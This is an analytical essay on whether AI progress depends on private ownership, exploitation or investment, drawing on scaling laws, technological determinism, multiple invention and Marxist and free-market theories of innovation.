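# Does AI progress depend on who owns it?

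## The question and what it turns on

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly under a particular set of rules about who owns productive assets, who funds investment and who receives the returns. Private companies own most of the leading systems, investors fund them in the hope of profit, and much of the writing used to train them came from people who received nothing for that use. Critics and defenders of this economic arrangement disagree about whether the improvement depends on it.

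For the critics, Ward (2026), in *What you hate about AI is the capitalism*, writes of "the fundamental exploitation and extraction upon which this tech relies". A blog post, Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), gives the engineering view: "the way to increase intelligence is through ever more resources", namely computing, data and electrical power. No owner appears in that list. (The post goes on to ask who would rule a data centre full of artificial geniuses, so its author hardly thinks ownership unimportant.)

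Ward's word "relies" can describe how companies built AI, or it can mean that nobody could have built it otherwise. Ward supports the first claim with examples of unpaid writing and laid-off workers, but doesn't argue that models would stop improving if their owners behaved better.

Some on the left do predict a stall, but on other grounds. Dan Kagan-Kans, in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (2026), quotes the magazine n+1, which wrote in autumn 2025 that the AI bubble would burst and that the technology's improvement "will stall". Kagan-Kans thinks left-wing magazines and academics have talked themselves out of taking AI seriously by describing a language model as autocomplete, a device for guessing the next word, and treating that description as proof that little can come of it. Kagan-Kans replies that a simple step, repeated trillions of times, can produce something complex,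 and that developers now also train models to give answers people prefer and to work through problems in stages. Three much stronger models came out within weeks of the n+1 piece. Kagan-Kans also says a financial crash "likely won't stop AI development", but gives no argument for this. The new models don't support the claim either, because investors were still putting in large sums when those models appeared.

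Gita Jackson replied in Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited* that the left's objection is to who benefits, while Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, largely sided with Kagan-Kans. They were partly addressing different questions, namely what AI can do and who gains from it. A person could answer both without knowing whether a different owner could have built AI.

### Four claims that sound alike

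"AI progress depends on capitalism" can mean any of these:

- The firm claim: progress depends on particular companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and would falter without them.
- The private-ownership claim: it depends on private owners seeking profit, whichever companies they happen to own.
- The exploitation claim: it depends on those owners taking something from others unfairly.
- The investment claim: it depends on somebody spending a very large amount of money.

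A railway tunnel shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose an owner digs one for $1 billion, having saved $50 million by underpaying the diggers, and expects $1.3 billion in fares. Someone had to provide the $1 billion, so the investment claim is true. The exploitation claim is false, even though exploitation took place, because the tunnel would still be profitable at the $1.05 billion it would cost with fair wages. The private-ownership claim is false if a state railway would have dug the same tunnel, but true if the state had the money and would never have taken the risk, even if every digger were paid fairly. The firm claim is false if another contractor could have done the work, regardless of whether the other claims are true.

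If expected fares fell to $1.02 billion, an owner who had to cover costs would dig only by underpaying, whether the railway was state-owned or private. That would make the exploitation claim true without necessarily making the private-ownership claim true.

Supporters of free markets also hold the private-ownership claim. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that under nationalisation officials would choose which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and that innovation would stagnate without rival experiments. R Street does not regard private ownership as exploitative. Its essay also gives little support to the firm claim, since it points out that the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms a few years ago.

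Some critics accept much of the same causal explanation but dislike the result. *The silent bomb* (Links, 2026), from a socialist journal, traces the AI race to "the structure of ownership and competition" and calls its pace excessive. But it also attributes the race to rivalry between major powers, which would continue under a different owner.

Other socialists want to take the technology over, which commits them to thinking it could do well under different owners. The World Socialist Web Site (WSWS 2026) opposes moratoriums because they would freeze a tool that could help liberate people. Dustin Guastella, in Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that companies built AI "by robbing the collective work of humanity" and concludes that the public should own it. His proposal would be much less appealing if AI did badly under public ownership. So one can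 believe that AI grew out of exploitation without believing that it depends on exploitation.

Writers on every side of the ownership debate accept that AI progress needs heavy investment. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, a 2026 article in a journal of critical communication studies, describes AI's growing dependence on giant data centres, specialised chip factories and dedicated energy systems. Changing the owner would not remove the cost of building these. Chapman (2026), in *AI Socialism*, wants workers and the public to run AI, but still asks who would buy the chips and pay for the buildings, and how a small public laboratory would compete for skilled staff.

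### How a large model is made

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To set them, a developer collects an enormous amount of text, splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and trains the model on them using specialised chips in data centres. At each step, the model predicts the next token. The software then compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable.

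Researchers choose the model's design and the mixture of data, and run smaller experiments to find out which choices work. Other people filter violent or abusive material, write sample answers, or rate the model's answers. Developers use the ratings to train the model towards responses people prefer.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For the usual design a rule of thumb puts it at

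C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

A scaling law is a fitted formula relating a model's performance to its compute, size and data. One simple form is

L = E + k × C⁻ᵃ.

Here L is the model's average error in predicting text, E is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and k and a are constants that researchers estimate from earlier training runs. Take a = 0.05, purely for illustration. Ten times the compute then cuts the removable part of the error by about 11 per cent, and a hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21 per cent. Steady gains require spending that multiplies, which is where the investment claim gets its force. (Lower prediction error does not translate neatly into any particular skill, so the formula is a guide to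 capability and no more.)

The formula has no term for the owner and doesn't specify who will pay for the compute, C. Ownership could therefore greatly affect the amount of compute without changing what a given amount achieves, and much of the argument depends on which of these two effects people mean.

AI improves through algorithmic progress as well as through more compute. Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same performance with less compute. *Scaling Laws and Likely Limits to AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes several advances that do not come simply from making models bigger, including getting a model to write out its intermediate steps and training it on artificially generated data. Analysts combine compute and algorithmic progress in a measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods.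 If a developer uses four times as much compute, and better methods make each operation worth three of the old ones, effective compute rises twelvefold.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* adds that whoever downloads the weights still needs computing power and expertise to use them. Outsiders can modify an open-weight model without its developer's permission, but they do not get the data or the machines used to produce it.

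### Three meanings of exploitation

Data and human judgement are the ingredients over which critics most often use the word "exploitation", and they use it in different senses.

Exploitation, in Karl Marx's sense, is the owner's taking of surplus value, which is the difference between the value workers produce and the wages they receive. If a worker adds $500 of value in a day and earns $300, the surplus is $200. Even a well-paid worker can be exploited in this sense. *Reflections on Rezgar Akrawi's Article on Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the site libcom, criticizes Akrawi's article for not systematically tying its argument to the theory of value. The essay argues that this reduces exploitation to a "general, almost moral term" and leaves unexplained how profit arises.

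In its more everyday sense, exploitation means taking unfair advantage of somebody's weak position. Richard Kirk of the University of California, Los Angeles, recalls *Time* magazine's 2023 report on the Kenyan workers who filtered scenes of murder and sexual abuse out of training data for OpenAI's contractor Sama, some for as little as $1.32 an hour. Kirk argues that weak labour protections help draw technology firms to such places. Whether a case counts as exploitation depends on what terms one thinks would have been fair, which people will judge by local wages, the harm of the work or what the company could afford.

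Companies also take some work without any bargain or compensation. Ward says that when they collect writing and pictures from the internet, they bypass the wage relation entirely. The political theorist Jodi Dean, in *AI is Capital* (2026), describes value that is "socially produced and privately appropriated". Senator Bernie Sanders gives a similar reason for his bill to put half of AI companies' stock into a public fund, according to Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026).

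| Case | Surplus value | Unfair advantage | Uncompensated taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A highly paid engineer at a profitable AI company | Yes | Probably not | No |
| A worker who filters violent text for a dollar or two an hour | Yes, if the employer profits | Critics say yes | No |
| A novelist whose book a company copies into its training data without payment | Not directly, as there is no wage | Open to dispute | Yes |

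The question changes with the definition of exploitation. Under Marx's definition, any profit from hired labour counts, so asking whether AI can advance without exploitation is nearly the same as asking whether it can advance without profit-seeking owners. The claim about exploitation is then almost the same as the claim about private ownership. If exploitation means taking without compensation, it doesn't depend on private ownership, because a state laboratory or a university that collects the same text without paying does the same thing as a company. If it means taking unfair advantage of others, the two claims remain distinct, and ownership is exploitative when its returns come from taking such advantage, for example through unpaid data or underpaid labour. Whether AI firms fit this description is disputed.

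### Pace and direction

How fast AI improves is a separate question from what developers improve it for. In *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) base their argument on a related distinction. A model that mixes up facts or falls for silly tricks has a technological problem. Who pays for its electricity, and whether publishers lose revenue to it, are questions about incentives in a capitalist system. In their example, the same AI assistant could free a doctor to spend longer with each patient, or managers could use it to give that doctor five times the patients and dismiss the other four doctors. Schneier and Sanders want to steer AI towards public benefit, and they say explicitly that slowing it down should not be the goal.

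The separation is useful but not clean. Schneier and Sanders class flattery as a technological problem, but they explain it by the developers' choice to train models that please users, which looks like an incentive. They also say that nothing about the technology requires companies to keep retraining models at the largest possible scale. If they are right, the owner's choice of direction has a large effect on pace, because an owner who preferred small, cheap models would buy less compute and, other things equal, advance the frontier more slowly. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* similarly links the pursuit of ever larger systems to the companies that control the resources for building them.

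Many objections to AI's present owners concern only the direction of progress, not its speed. Mitra (2025), in *AI as politic of class exploitation*, imagines inventors who, instead of improving on the horse carriage by inventing the automobile, build an unreliable imitation of the driver and leave the real driver to correct its mistakes. Such inventors might still make rapid progress. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), a reply to Guastella, argues that AI's purpose is to cheapen labour and that public ownership would not change this. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) raises the concern that public ownership would leave the decisions with an elite. All these objections could be correct even if AI improved at the same speed under public ownership. Some people doubt that anyone has much choice about AI's direction. Barnett, Besiroglu and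 Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, call AI that fully replaces human workers inevitable. Dean, in *The inevitability fetish*, considers such talk essential to the industry's fundraising.

### What evidence would tell the claims apart

The answer rests largely on whether "depend" means that progress would stop under different owners or that it would slow. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year under present owners and would grow fivefold under others. A system that needs a hundredfold increase would arrive in two years under present owners and in a little under three under the others. Ownership would make a real difference to the pace of progress, but a forecast that progress would stall would still be wrong.

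If the firm claim is right, leaders should keep their lead. A large developer effect, which is the part of a model's performance explained by which organisation built it after accounting for compute and date, would support the claim. The claim would be weaker if several rivals matched each advance within months. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, complicates this test because a rival that catches up by distilling the leader's model still depended on the leader.

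The ideal test of the private-ownership claim would give a company and a public laboratory the same chips, staff and data and compare the results. Nobody is likely to run it, so the evidence has to come from history and from current projects with other kinds of owner. Both are easy to misread, because a public laboratory that lags may lack money rather than motive, and one that keeps up may be relying on methods that private firms paid to discover. The most informative cases would be those where a public or non-profit body had resources comparable to a private firm's and either did original work or failed.

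The exploitation claim depends mostly on costs, as in the tunnel. If paying data workers and the owners of training text fairly would add little to a developer's budget, progress could continue without the unfairness. The claim would be stronger if developers could not get permission to use the text at any price they could afford, and models trained without it were much worse. Evidence that companies underpaid people does not establish the claim, since an owner may keep savings that the project never needed.

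The investment claim is the easiest to connect with the scaling laws. If it is right, capability follows spending on compute, no matter who spends the money, and a long fall in investment would slow improvement. If investment collapsed and models kept improving for years through better methods alone, that would count against the claim. But researchers use a lot of compute to find those methods, so a few years of good progress after a crash could still be the result of earlier spending.

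## The argument that technology follows its own course

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a course that human choices and institutions do little to alter. If it is right, the owners of AI may affect when a system arrives but hardly whether it does. Barnett and colleagues hold an unusually strong version. They founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and their essay closes by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. Their argument comes to this:

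1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses.
2. Once the earlier inventions exist, people working independently make the next one at about the same time.
3. Societies with no contact arrive at the same basic technologies when they face similar problems.
4. If a technology offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, and nothing else does the job as well, those who abstain fall behind. Attempts to prevent it can only cause delay.
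5. AI that can fully replace human workers is a technology of this kind.
6. So somebody will build it, whatever anyone decides now.

This argument depends on competition as well as technology. Barnett and colleagues write of physical constraints combined with "unavoidable economic incentives", so they assume rivals who gain by getting ahead. A single owner, or rivals who had agreed to go slowly, could abstain without falling behind competitors.

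They also address the obvious counterexamples. Countries could restrict nuclear power, they argue, because coal, oil and gas did the same job, while human cloning has been feasible for only about one generation and would take decades to give anyone an advantage. As examples of restrictions that failed, they cite Catholic monarchies' censorship of the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. But in all three cases, governments were trying to stop the spread of a technology that somebody had already invented. The cases are therefore good evidence that people will copy a useful technology, but weaker evidence that somebody would always have paid to develop it.

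### Simultaneous invention

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both submitted papers for a telephone to the US patent office on 14 February 1876. (Barnett and colleagues put Bell first, as does Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, but Kevin Kelly's *Convergence*, a chapter of *What Technology Wants*, puts Gray ahead by three hours.) Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, on opposite sides of the Atlantic, found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886.

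In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of cases in which several people had independently made the same discovery or invention, under the title "Are Inventions Inevitable?". They found 148, most of them involving people who succeeded within a decade of each other, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*. The sociologist Robert Merton later argued that all discoveries are in principle "multiples" of this kind, and that the ones made only once need special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives one of his examples, Henry Cavendish, whose results remained unknown after his death until other scientists found them again.

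Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of duplicates cannot show how common duplication is, because it leaves out everything that only one person discovered. Kelly answers that most duplicates go unrecorded, since researchers drop a project when somebody else publishes first. He cites a 1974 survey of 1,718 American academic scientists, in which 46 per cent thought others had anticipated their work once or twice and 16 per cent three times or more. A survey of 203 British high-energy physicists gave similar figures. So duplication is probably common, at least among scientists who read the same journals and work on the same problems.

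The psychologist Dean Simonton pooled several lists into 1,546 cases and counted how many had two discoverers, three, four and so on. Kelly reports that the counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that appears when many people each have a small, independent chance of success. If μ is the average number of people who make a given discovery in some period, the chance that exactly k people make it is

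P(k) = μᵏ × e^(−μ) / k!

and the chance that nobody does is e^(−μ).

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that the individual inventor was replaceable, but it doesn't show that the laboratories were. Suppose 1,000 researchers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a certain discovery within ten years. The expected number who succeed, μ, is then 1, and there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody does. If one researcher dies, that chance is still 37 per cent to the nearest whole number. If half the laboratories close, μ falls to 0.5, the chance that nobody succeeds rises to 61 per cent, and the average wait for the discovery doubles from ten years to twenty.

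Merton's theory of multiple discovery allows for the influence of incentives. His *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) says that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. Somebody has to pay those investigators or offer them a reward. Bell and Gray both sought a patent on the telephone. Without patents, both might have worked on something else, so having a second inventor would not have ensured that the telephone was invented.

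Duplicate discoveries that arose under different institutions are more informative. Kelly recounts that during the Second World War, six nuclear research teams independently found the four-factor formula, which physicists use to calculate whether a chain reaction will sustain itself. Three of the teams were American, and the others were French, German and Soviet, so the formula didn't depend on one country's economic arrangement. However, four of the teams treated it only as theory. The other two built it into their experiments, and one of those produced a bomb. A few good physicists could find the formula, but building the bomb also required an enormous industrial programme. A frontier AI model is more like the bomb in this respect.

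Kelly also distinguishes a general invention from its particular form. At least 23 people made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison, using different filaments, wires and bases. Kelly considers the electric bulb inevitable but every detail of it open, and he says the details depend partly on the economics of who funds the work.

### Societies with no contact

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from the Spanish for over 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, the number zero and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude from this that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

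Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a point-by-point reply that the Cosmos Institute published, answers that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts. The Incas loaded goods onto llamas and never harnessed them to a vehicle. Many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never formed a centralised state. (Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to help workers rather than replace them, so both sides of this exchange have a product to promote.)

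Drago objects that no evidence could ever count against the theory if its defenders can reply, with no time limit, that Mexico would eventually have put the wheel to use. The treatment of cloning has the same weakness. If a generation of abstaining from cloning is little evidence against the theory, then the theory allows for delays longer than most AI forecasts cover. Barnett and colleagues also count writing as a case of convergence, although Mesopotamia had it more than two thousand years before Mesoamerica did. Convergence on that timescale is compatible with almost any rate of AI progress over the next decade.

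### How competition removes choices

Allan Dafoe studied technological determinism as an academic and later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described a split among scholars. Those who study one invention closely find people arguing, taking wrong turns and making choices, while those who look across centuries find steady trends that nobody seems to control. Dafoe thinks both groups are right, and that competition explains how they can be.

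At first a group can do what it likes with a new technology, but it needs resources to survive and spread, and it must compete and sometimes fight for them. Once one group gains an edge from the technology, the others must adopt it too or gradually lose their resources to that group. People also anticipate this and adapt before anyone undersells or attacks them, so the pressure exists in peacetime too. An old argument against determinism was that technology only opens a door. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

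Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for 200 to 250 years, gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and, in his telling, paid them not to make guns until the skill was lost. The sea protected Japan from the consequences until 1853, when the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. Within 15 years, Japan had a new government determined to learn Western industry.

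The mechanism works only if rivals cannot agree on restraint, the technology helps them win whatever they are competing for, and they can reach anyone who abstains. Japan, for example, went two centuries without a rival forcing it to adopt technology it had abstained from. Dafoe accepts that military competition has weakened in modern times. He also thinks that if humanity could coordinate globally, it could limit its use of AI to what was safe, so he doesn't regard the pressure as inescapable.

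The mechanism does not require private ownership, because a government that fears another government is under the same pressure as a company that fears another company. This is a good reason to doubt that AI development would end if private companies lost control of it, so long as states remained rivals. But the mechanism best explains why people adopt what a rival already has. Perry's steamships existed before anyone in Japan had to respond to them. When nobody has built a technology yet, the pressure comes from what people expect it to do.

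Drago argues that governments and donors can change which technologies come first. For a long time solar and wind power could not compete with fossil fuels, and public subsidies kept them going until they could. Barnett and colleagues would say that energy is an easy case because fossil fuels have substitutes, but these substitutes became competitive because people paid to develop them. Drago adds that the AI industry itself began with decisions that weren't obviously profitable. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI started as a non-profit with a billion-dollar donation. Drago says that such choices brought general AI decades closer. That figure is a guess, but the examples show that people took some of the important early steps without expecting an immediate profit.

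Dafoe is more doubtful about steering, because it requires finding two workable paths that the market isn't already pursuing and predicting where each one leads. His example is training models on people's ratings of their answers, a technique that researchers worried about safety helped to develop. He suggests that without them, the market might have demanded something similar about two years later. An error of two years can be large in a forecast of AI, though it would be negligible in a history of civilisation.

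### Belief and money

Dafoe also argues that AI breakthroughs have a natural time window. The ideas behind neural networks, the kind of program that underlies language models, existed long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. Once it was, any doctoral student could experiment, and somebody was bound to find out what worked.

That fits the start of the current boom. *AI's Scale*, an essay by the sociologist MacKenzie (2026) in the *London Review of Books*, describes how AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012 with an error rate 40 per cent below that of its best conventional rival. AlexNet was a neural network running on two Nvidia graphics chips in a student's bedroom. For the next two years or so, a typical project still used no more than about eight chips. Since then, the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, to a scale at which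 no doctoral student can experiment. Meta, for example, is building a data centre in Louisiana whose footprint would cover much of Manhattan.

So somebody had to believe in scaling enough to pay for it. MacKenzie quotes OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman describing the company's early conviction that neural networks would keep improving with scale as a "religious, level of belief". In 2020 a team at OpenAI tested this on its own models and found that their predictions of the next word improved smoothly with more compute, data and parameters. MacKenzie calls these scaling laws "empirical generalisations, not laws of physics", but he takes them seriously, partly because investors do. He cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that companies will spend $2.9 trillion on data centres between 2025 and 2028.

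Jodi Dean argues that investors would not put billions into a technology whose uses are still unclear without the talk of inevitability, and that companies could not buy the data, computing and energy to build it without that money. The claim that AI is inevitable therefore helps to make it so. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe a similar loop without Dean's hostility to the industry. They argue that people who believe AI will transform society have a reason to build it first, and that their race brings the transformation closer.

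Dean gives no evidence about what persuades investors, who might be looking at sales. AI progress also differs from a bank run, where fear alone is enough to cause the collapse people fear. Belief can lead companies to buy more compute, but it doesn't determine what that compute will achieve. OpenAI's 2020 measurements, for example, could have come out differently. MacKenzie gives a case where faith in scale fails. Much of the Maltese text online is bad machine translation, and a language specialist told him that a model trained on all of it is much worse than one trained on carefully chosen text.

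### Moore's law as a shared target

The chip industry had a trend of this mixed kind for decades. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he forecast that it would double every two years instead. A new generation of chips requires new printing machines, materials and design software, which different firms make. A supplier that finishes a machine two years early has no customers for it, and a chip maker that is two years late loses customers to its rivals. Moore's forecast, known as Moore's law, gave all these firms a date to work towards. From the 1990s the industry also published joint roadmaps that set out what each generation would need.

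Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* gives three kinds of evidence that technology follows a fixed path. Two of them, independent invention and convergence between continents, reappear in the Mechanize essay. The third is that some measurable trends hold steady whatever people do to shift them, and Kelly's example is Moore's law. But if thousands of engineers were working to keep that trend going, its steadiness is much weaker evidence that it was independent of their choices. The target still had to be physically achievable. The industry could not have doubled the number of components on a chip every month just by agreeing to do so.

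Fisher and Severini trace how the futurists Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil used the growth of computer hardware as a template for technological progress in general. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but expects a new one to replace it, so that overall growth stays exponential. This larger claim leaves out the chip makers' coordination. No roadmap covers technology as a whole, and nobody is responsible for making sure that each successor arrives on time.

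Dafoe calls scaling laws our generation's Moore's law because they seem to let people predict years ahead how large models will be and how well they will perform. But model size depends on budgets, which scaling laws don't predict.

A trend that continues because people believe in it can still support a forecast. Anyone who planned around Moore's law in 1980 did well for a long time, regardless of how much of the trend came from physics and how much from coordination. The distinction matters when the belief fails. Altman has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it. If so, compute that grows fourfold every year adds the same amount of intelligence every year. If budgets then stopped growing while chips gave twice the compute per dollar every two years, compute would grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and the annual gain in intelligence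 would fall to a quarter of what it was, leaving aside any improvement in methods.

The forecast therefore depends on stated conditions, such as a rate of investment, and the smooth past trend gives little warning of when those conditions will fail. MacKenzie notes that financial markets seldom respond to diminishing returns with a gentle decline in enthusiasm. Fear of missing out keeps money coming in until some event, perhaps a small one, frightens everyone at once. In early 2025, a cheaply trained model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek briefly looked like such an event.

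### "Someone else will build it"

Barnett and colleagues say that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. Dean says people usually take these others to be another country, another firm or an unknown hacker. Kelly has noticed that all the inventors he has known, whatever they think of determinism, rushed to publish or patent before somebody else could.

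Suppose five companies could each build a certain system within three years. If any one of them dropped out, the other four would still build it on time, so each company can truthfully say that its own withdrawal wouldn't delay the system. But that doesn't mean the system would be built if all five withdrew.

Drago adds that people who really thought their cause inevitable would not need to recruit for it, and compares Mechanize with Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to start one. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because one can work to speed up something that would happen anyway, and Barnett and colleagues want full automation sooner because they expect it to bring medical cures and abundance. But if a small company's hiring can change when automation arrives, larger decisions about money and ownership could change it more.

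The argument that technology follows its own course counts against the claim that AI progress depends on particular companies. It does not show that progress would continue if something affected all of those companies together, such as a binding treaty, a shortage of advanced chips or a loss of confidence among investors. Whether others would then step in depends on who else has the chips, money and staff. A change in the economic arrangement would also affect every company under it at once, so we can infer very little about its effects from the fact that each company is replaceable today.

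## Theories of whether innovation needs private ownership

Predicting how new ownership rules would affect AI requires an account of why people improve technology. Marxists have two conflicting accounts, which Roemer (1986) printed together in *Analytical Marxism*. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that the growth of technology explains forms of ownership, while the historian Robert Brenner argued the reverse.

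### Cohen and Brenner

Cohen used "productive forces" to mean tools, machines, raw materials and buildings, as well as people's strength, skill and technical knowledge. "Relations of production" are the economic powers people have over these forces. A wage worker, for example, controls his labour but not the tools he uses, and a slave controls neither. In AI, chips and know-how are productive forces, and a company's control of its data centre is a relation of production.

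The development thesis, as Cohen put it, is that "the productive forces tend to grow in power throughout history". Levine and Wright (1980), in *Rationality and Class Struggle*, reconstruct his reasoning roughly as follows:

1. People are at least somewhat rational, so they take the means to satisfy pressing wants when they know of them.
2. They live in scarcity and can satisfy few wants without effort.
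3. They are intelligent enough to find better ways of producing.
4. So they improve production over time, and rarely go back to worse methods.

Cohen added that a given level of technology fits only some forms of ownership. He argued that slavery could not be the general condition of workers in a society with computers, because slaves educated enough to do the work would revolt and win. In his view, people eventually replace a form of ownership that holds technology back.

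G. A. Cohen thought that technology improves only through the incentives that ownership gives people, and that forms of ownership which stop this improvement don't last, according to Chibber's *What Is Living and What Is Dead in the Marxist Theory* (2011). Cohen considered capitalism necessary for rapid industrialisation because workers who controlled their own output would not freely accept the sacrifices it required. He expected premature socialist revolutions to end in a return to capitalism, and he saw the Soviet collapse as confirming his theory, according to Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022).

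Cohen's theory implies that AI progress will continue in the long run, under private owners for as long as they advance it and under someone else after that. The theory gives no timetable for this change. Cohen accepted that a ruling class can hold on to an obsolete arrangement, so a delay of thirty years would be compatible with his theory.

His critics doubt that people replace bad arrangements so reliably. Levine and Wright argue that people can have an interest in a change without being organised enough to bring it about. Chibber adds that people must know of a better form of ownership and be able to achieve it, and that those who gain from the existing form will defend it. The sociologist Alan Carling tried to repair the theory by arguing that societies compete, and that the more productive ones win wars and markets, which spreads their forms of ownership. This is the same mechanism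 Dafoe describes for steamships. Chibber isn't persuaded that it rescues Cohen's theory. If Carling were right, a country whose laboratories built better AI would push others towards its form of ownership, whether public or private.

Adam Smith thought self-interest leads people to specialise, trade, cut costs and innovate. Brenner objected that Smith took production for the market for granted, when for most of history people avoided it. Peasants who held their own land grew a bit of everything, because a family that depended on buying food could starve after a bad harvest. Lords lived by taking part of the crop by force. A lord who wanted more income did better to invest in soldiers than in better tools, because his peasants had no reason to use the tools well and he could not dismiss those who didn't. Output per person therefore stagnated, even though peasants and lords both acted sensibly.

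On this account, continuous growth began only where producers had lost direct access to land and nobody could make a living by force. People then had to buy what they needed, so they had to sell something. They could keep selling only if they matched the lowest price, so those who failed to cut costs went out of business.

Brenner's theory is that producers innovate because they will fail if they fall behind. Private ownership alone cannot be what he had in mind, since feudal lords were private owners too. A young AI company living on investors' money faces this risk. Google and Meta face less of it, because their advertising income would sustain them for years without a new model. They still spend heavily on AI, presumably because they expect rivals to threaten that income. A public laboratory with a guaranteed budget would face little such pressure unless its government feared another government.

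Brenner wanted to explain how whole economies came to grow continuously, and he didn't deny that people under other systems made individual improvements. His theory gives some reason to doubt that a world without market competition would keep improving AI for generations. It gives much less reason to doubt that a public laboratory could do so in a capitalist world, where it could buy chips from suppliers that have to compete.

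### AI as organised labour

The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli argues that an AI system's ability comes from the people whose work it imitates. His lecture *Vectors for Workers* (2025) revives an idea from Adam Smith and the Victorian inventor Charles Babbage that employers first divide a job into simple steps, and then somebody builds a machine to carry them out. The French mathematician Gaspard de Prony had divided the calculation of logarithm tables in this way among human calculators, and Babbage designed his Difference Engine, a forerunner of the computer, to do the same steps mechanically. Pasquinelli thinks today's models repeat this on a global scale, since developers train them on the recorded work of a vast number of people and the models reproduce the patterns in it.

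If so, the owner of a model has captured an ability that other people's cooperation created, and another owner could capture it too. Pasquinelli still gives capitalists a large part in deciding what gets automated. Employers bring in machines where wages are high and workers resist, he says, while under another system people might automate to pay workers fairly, make useful goods or save resources. But he doesn't say what would keep developers improving their machines in such a system, which is what Brenner thought needed explaining. The theory also fits some AI systems less well than others. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate.

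### Whether socialism could take AI over

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology, thinks socialists have been too quick to treat machines as neutral equipment that a better government could put to better use. In *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, he argues that today's AI reflects its owners' choices. Companies decided to keep models closed, run them in distant data centres, charge by use and make them converse like a person. He also argues that an assembly could not decide in advance what AI should be for, because what people want from it changes as they use it. Morozov would rather have many cities, cooperatives and movements build their own systems and find out what they want from AI by using them.

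His target was Aaron Benanav, who teaches global development at Cornell University and has designed a socialist economy in some detail. Firms in Benanav's scheme still compete and trade, using points, but they cannot turn leftover points into personal income or keep them to finance future investment. Investment Boards choose which large projects to fund, and their members are technical experts and elected representatives of workers, consumers and the wider society.

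In The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, Benanav replies that Morozov never says who would pay. A school could try out existing AI tools from its ordinary budget. But if a custom system for a whole district cost 20 to 30 million points, and the education sector had 100 million to invest that year, somebody would have to decide what to give up to fund it. He adds that states have often funded the big coordinated efforts, including the internet and solar energy.

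Benanav's problem is far larger for frontier models. A board could approve spending on the scale of today's data centres, but it would have to justify choosing that over housing, hospitals and clean power. Benanav himself would put green energy first. (His low opinion of AI rests partly on the outdated claim that companies keep announcing agents and never deliver them.) AI would probably advance more slowly under his boards because voters wanted other things more, not because public owners were incapable of advancing it.

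Morozov replies again in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*. He refuses to supply a blueprint and borrows an argument from two free-market economists, James Buchanan and Viktor Vanberg. They wrote in 1991 that a market has no goal to be judged against, and that its merit is letting people try new things. Even an all-knowing, benevolent planner, they argued, could not plan for ideas that nobody has had yet. Morozov wants socialists to offer the same freedom to experiment without the pressure to make a profit.

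That is a good argument for letting many people try things, but less clearly one for private ownership, since Benanav's firms could experiment too. The difficulty comes when a new idea needs a billion dollars to test. Under capitalism, an inventor turned down by one investor can go to another. Benanav's system has one board per sector, so an inventor the board rejected might have nowhere else to go. Benanav could meet this objection by having several boards with separate budgets, though they would be harder to coordinate.

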